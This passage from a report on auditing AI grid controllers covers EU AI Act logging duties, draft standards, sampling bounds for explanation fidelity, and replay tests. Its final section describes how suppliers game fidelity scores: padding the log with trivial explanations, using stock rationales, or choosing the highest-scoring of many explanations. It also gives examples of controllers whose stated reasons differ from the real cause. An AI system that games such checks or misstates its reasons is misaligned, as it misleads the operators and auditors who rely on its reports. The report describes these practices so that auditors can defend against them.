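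Where the right applies, it covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but Mahale observes that it does not extend to how the system produced its output. Someone refused a loan could learn that a credit score counted against them without learning what determined the score.

For infrastructure, the Act's explanation duties therefore serve the utility, its operators and the authorities, and the public depends on them to ask the right questions.

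### The draft logging standard

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, so it lists no required fields for a grid controller. The biometric systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result.

Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*. But Mahale found that the Commission's request for a logging standard only requires it to cover everything in Article 12. That doesn't specify what logs should contain, because the Act leaves their content to the standard.

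The draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment from 28 May to 20 August 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the duties begin. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system functioned, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The network that ordered the L7 shift because it was 17:40 could pass both checks.

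Other parts of the draft are more helpful to investigators. The draft counts an expected change that did not happen as an event, which would cover a controller that failed to act on an overload. The provider has to match the level of traceability to the hazards it has identified. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months. However, the draft counts disruption of infrastructure as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights.

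Much of the technical detail will come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the Act. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier draft of the international standard, lists timestamps, component identifiers, error messages and recovery steps among the information to log. Operator interventions also trigger a log entry, which would fill a gap in many language-model systems. But the draft imposes no fixed format, and the summary mentions neither rejected alternatives nor the random numbers that a replay would need.

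According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 the publication of EN 18286, a quality management standard and the first to give providers a legal presumption of conformity under the Act. As Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, the presumption covers Article 17, so a company that follows EN 18286 gets no such presumption for its logs. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how standards bodies draft these standards.

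### Claims that a log "satisfies" the Act

Some developers already advertise compliance. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (Help Net Security, 2026) is by a developer building a tool that cryptographically signs each log entry and chains each signature to the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. The developer claims that any design based on these principles "will satisfy what Article 12 is getting at", but acknowledges that the Act prescribes no specific fields and does not require tamper-proof logs.

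Signed logs are useful because they let an investigator check that nobody has edited an entry since the system wrote it. But a signature doesn't show that the entry was true. If the system logged "stopped as a precaution" when the real cause was glare on the floor, the signature would still be valid. A signature also can't show that the system recorded everything relevant.

Similarly, a high trace score does not by itself show that a system satisfies the Act. The simulated warehouse robot scored about 98% or more on its three trace metrics, but there is no legal threshold for such scores. A provider could use them as evidence that its logging works reliably. It would still have to show that the logged events serve the three purposes in Article 12, and meet the separate duties on information, oversight, testing and accuracy. An auditor can check the claim that a log identifies the software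 version and line limit for 99% of decisions, but not the claim that the log is "99% compliant".

### Aviation guidance and an American initiative

The Act leaves most AI requirements in some sectors, including civil aviation, to sectoral law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance distinguishes the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations from those that engineers and investigators need during development or after an event.

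For the first group, EASA asks the applicant to decide which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when the user should receive it. For the second, it asks for recorded data that can be used to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. This is much more specific than Article 13, and it fits the experiments in which air traffic controllers wanted little detail at work but more in training. EASA sets no general minimum for fidelity either. A utility could still borrow the method by writing down who needs an explanation for each of an AI controller's outputs, and how soon.

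The US electricity research institute EPRI has an initiative called SAFERai.power. Its recommendations bind a utility only if a contract or a public authority adopts them, because EPRI is not a regulator. EASA, by contrast, can refuse to certify an aircraft system.

### Defining the decision and the metric

An auditor can supply the numbers that the law does not specify. Suppose a utility's AI controller makes a decision every five minutes (105,120 a year) and stores an explanation with each.

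The auditor first has to decide what counts as a decision. If only orders to generators count, the audit will miss every case in which the controller should have acted and did not. It is better to include every five-minute interval and record which software version was running in each.

The auditor next writes down the claim to test, which might be "The controller ordered the shift because L7 was overloaded, and would not have ordered it otherwise." Under this claim the overload was necessary for the order, so the auditor uses a deletion test. The auditor then defines what counts as a failure, for example that the controller still orders the shift when L7 is well below its limit. Completeness of the trace and agreement between text and log need separate definitions and results, because in a combined score a strong result on one measure could hide a weak result on another.

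All this has to happen before anyone sees the results, so that no one is tempted to change the definition to exclude awkward cases.

### Drawing the sample

Testing 105,120 explanations may take too long, so the auditor draws 300 decisions at random and finds no failures. If the true share of failures is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n decisions without a failure:

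upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n.

Explanations could still fail often in emergencies, meaning intervals in which a line is above its limit. If emergencies make up 1% of decisions, the sample contains about three of them. For three decisions without a failure, the formula gives 63%, so well over half of the explanations in emergencies could be wrong. If exactly half of the explanations in emergencies were wrong and all the others were right, a random sample of 300 would still contain no failures 22% of the time.

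The repair is to sample emergencies separately. The year contains about 1,051 of them, so the auditor can draw 300 emergencies and 300 ordinary decisions:

| Sample without any failures | Upper bound for the rest | Upper bound for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 decisions at random, about 3 of them emergencies | 1% | 63% |
| 300 ordinary decisions and 300 emergencies | 1% | 1% |

Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own. For both to hold together with 95% confidence, they rise to about 1.2%.

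If there are failures, the auditor must not simply pool the two samples. Suppose 30 of the 300 emergency explanations fail, and 3 of the 300 ordinary ones. The pooled rate is 33 ÷ 600, or 5.5%, but emergencies make up half of the sample and only 1% of the year. The rate for the whole year is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%

Neither figure is much use to the operators, who need the explanations most when a line is overloaded. The 10% should therefore appear separately, with its uncertainty range of roughly 7% to 14%.

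The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which decisions made during an emergency rarely are. An overload that lasts an hour produces 12 decisions in nearly identical conditions. If the 300 emergency decisions came from only 25 such hours, and the explanations within each hour tended to be right or wrong together, the sample would give little more information than 25 independent cases, and the bound would be about 11%. At 12 decisions per emergency, the whole year would contain about 88 separate emergencies. If the auditor tested one decision from each and found no failures, the bound for future emergencies of the same kind would be 3.3%. To reduce the bound further, the auditor needs more years of data or simulated emergencies, and should report the simulated ones separately.

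The auditor should identify emergencies from the meters rather than from the controller's warnings. Uber's driving system reported no faults on the night of the Tempe crash, so a sample based on its fault reports would have missed the trip.

An auditor should also account for missing records, because a system may lose them mostly when it is busy. If 6 of the 300 emergency traces are missing and the other 294 pass, the report should give both the failure rate without the missing traces (0%) and the worst case, in which all six would have failed (2%). The gap is much larger if a utility deletes its logs after six months, the legal minimum. An annual auditor then has records for only half the year, possibly without the winter peak.

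### Recomputing the explanations and testing them

For each sampled decision, the auditor loads the archived version of the controller, feeds in the recorded inputs and checks that it produces the same action. If it does not, the trace is incomplete or the software behaves differently between runs, and further tests on that decision would be hard to interpret. The auditor then recomputes the explanation with the same settings and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch can reveal a wrong software version, swapped column labels or an attribution method that used too few samples to give stable results.

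Recomputation cannot show that the method is sound, because a flawed method will give the same flawed answer again. To test that, the auditor has to change the inputs and see how the controller responds. For the L7 decision, the auditor can lower demand in the recorded case until L7 is at 90% of its limit, recalculate the power flow so that all the readings are consistent, and rerun the controller. If the explanation is right, the shift should disappear.

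A second test keeps L7 at 108% and changes only the time, from 17:40 to 11:00. The shift should stay, and a network that responds to the time of day would fail. This test is valuable because changing the clock leaves the electrical readings untouched, whereas lowering demand changes many of them at once. If the controller uses random numbers, the auditor has to run each test several times and rerun the unchanged case to see how much the results vary on their own.

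The tests can miss false explanations, so they need checking too. An auditor could build a few controllers with known behaviour, such as one whose decisions depend only on the time, and attach false explanations to 50 of their decisions. If the tests catch 45, their detection rate is 90%, and a 1% bound on the rate of false explanations rises to about 1.1% (1 ÷ 0.9). If they catch only 25, the bound rises to 2%. These corrections are approximate, because 50 cases give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, and real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

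### Reporting the result

An average fidelity score is a poor way to report all this. If 297 explanations in a random sample score 1.00 and three score 0, the average is 0.99, even though those three could be the only emergencies in the sample.

A useful report gives the number of failures in each group and an upper bound on the failure rate. It also lists the missing records, the share of decisions that did not replay correctly and the detection rate of the tests. For the controller, the main finding might read: "We tested one decision from each of 88 emergencies in 2028, under version 3.2, and found no explanation that failed. The true failure rate for such emergencies could be as high as 3.3%."

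The result also stops applying once the supplier retrains the network, because the old sample is evidence only about the previous version. The auditor can rerun the same recorded cases on the new version with fairly little effort, but should add new ones, since the supplier might have tuned the new version on the old cases.

### Why the log is not enough

An auditor with only the log can still find missing entries, check whether the written explanations match the record, and compare the controller's predictions with what happened.

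An auditor cannot establish from logs alone what caused a decision. If every overload last year came at the same time of day, a controller that responded to the overload and one that responded to the clock could have left identical logs. Replaying a single overload with the clock time changed might be enough to tell them apart.

The law provides only part of this access. From December 2027, a national authority will be able to demand the logs that a provider controls. Mahale notes that market surveillance authorities can also access documentation and the training and test data, but can obtain the source code only after other procedures have failed or proved insufficient. An auditor hired by the utility has none of these powers. The purchase contract should therefore give the utility the logs, an archived copy of every version of the controller, and a way to run each version on altered inputs.

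If suppliers object that these tests would expose trade secrets, the auditor can run them through an interface on the supplier's premises, without seeing the code or the network's weights. The supplier does give up control over which inputs the auditor tries.

### When a score becomes a target

Once a contract rewards suppliers for a high score, they will look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may not involve better explanations. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

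Suppose a contract requires 99% of explanations to pass. A supplier's explanations pass in 900 of the 1,000 intervals in which the controller acted, or 90%. The supplier then adds 9,000 calm intervals, each with the explanation "No line was above its limit, so no action was needed." All of these pass, so the score rises to 9,900 ÷ 10,000, or 99%, even though the same 100 explanations still fail.

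A supplier can raise the scores for logs and written explanations just as easily, with stock rationales or trivial facts. Even a deletion score rises if the supplier generates 20 explanations for each decision, runs the auditor's test on all of them and keeps the one that scores highest.

That method is harder to condemn, since choosing the explanation that scores best on a test can produce a better explanation. It fails when the test misses some causes. For example, if two identical current meters together triggered an alarm, a search that maximises the deletion score would select an explanation that names neither.

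None of this requires dishonesty. An engineering team that sees one number on its dashboard every week will tend to improve that number.

An auditor can make the metrics harder to game. The supplier should have to store each explanation at the time of the decision, before it knows which decisions the auditor will sample or which inputs the auditor will change. Some of the tests should be new each year. Pairing metrics such as support and coverage also helps, because padding or shortening an explanation improves one but worsens the other.

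How operators use the explanations is the hardest result to fake. If fidelity scores rise from one year to the next but simulator crews miss just as many staged errors, the utility has good reason to check how the supplier achieved the higher scores before paying for them.
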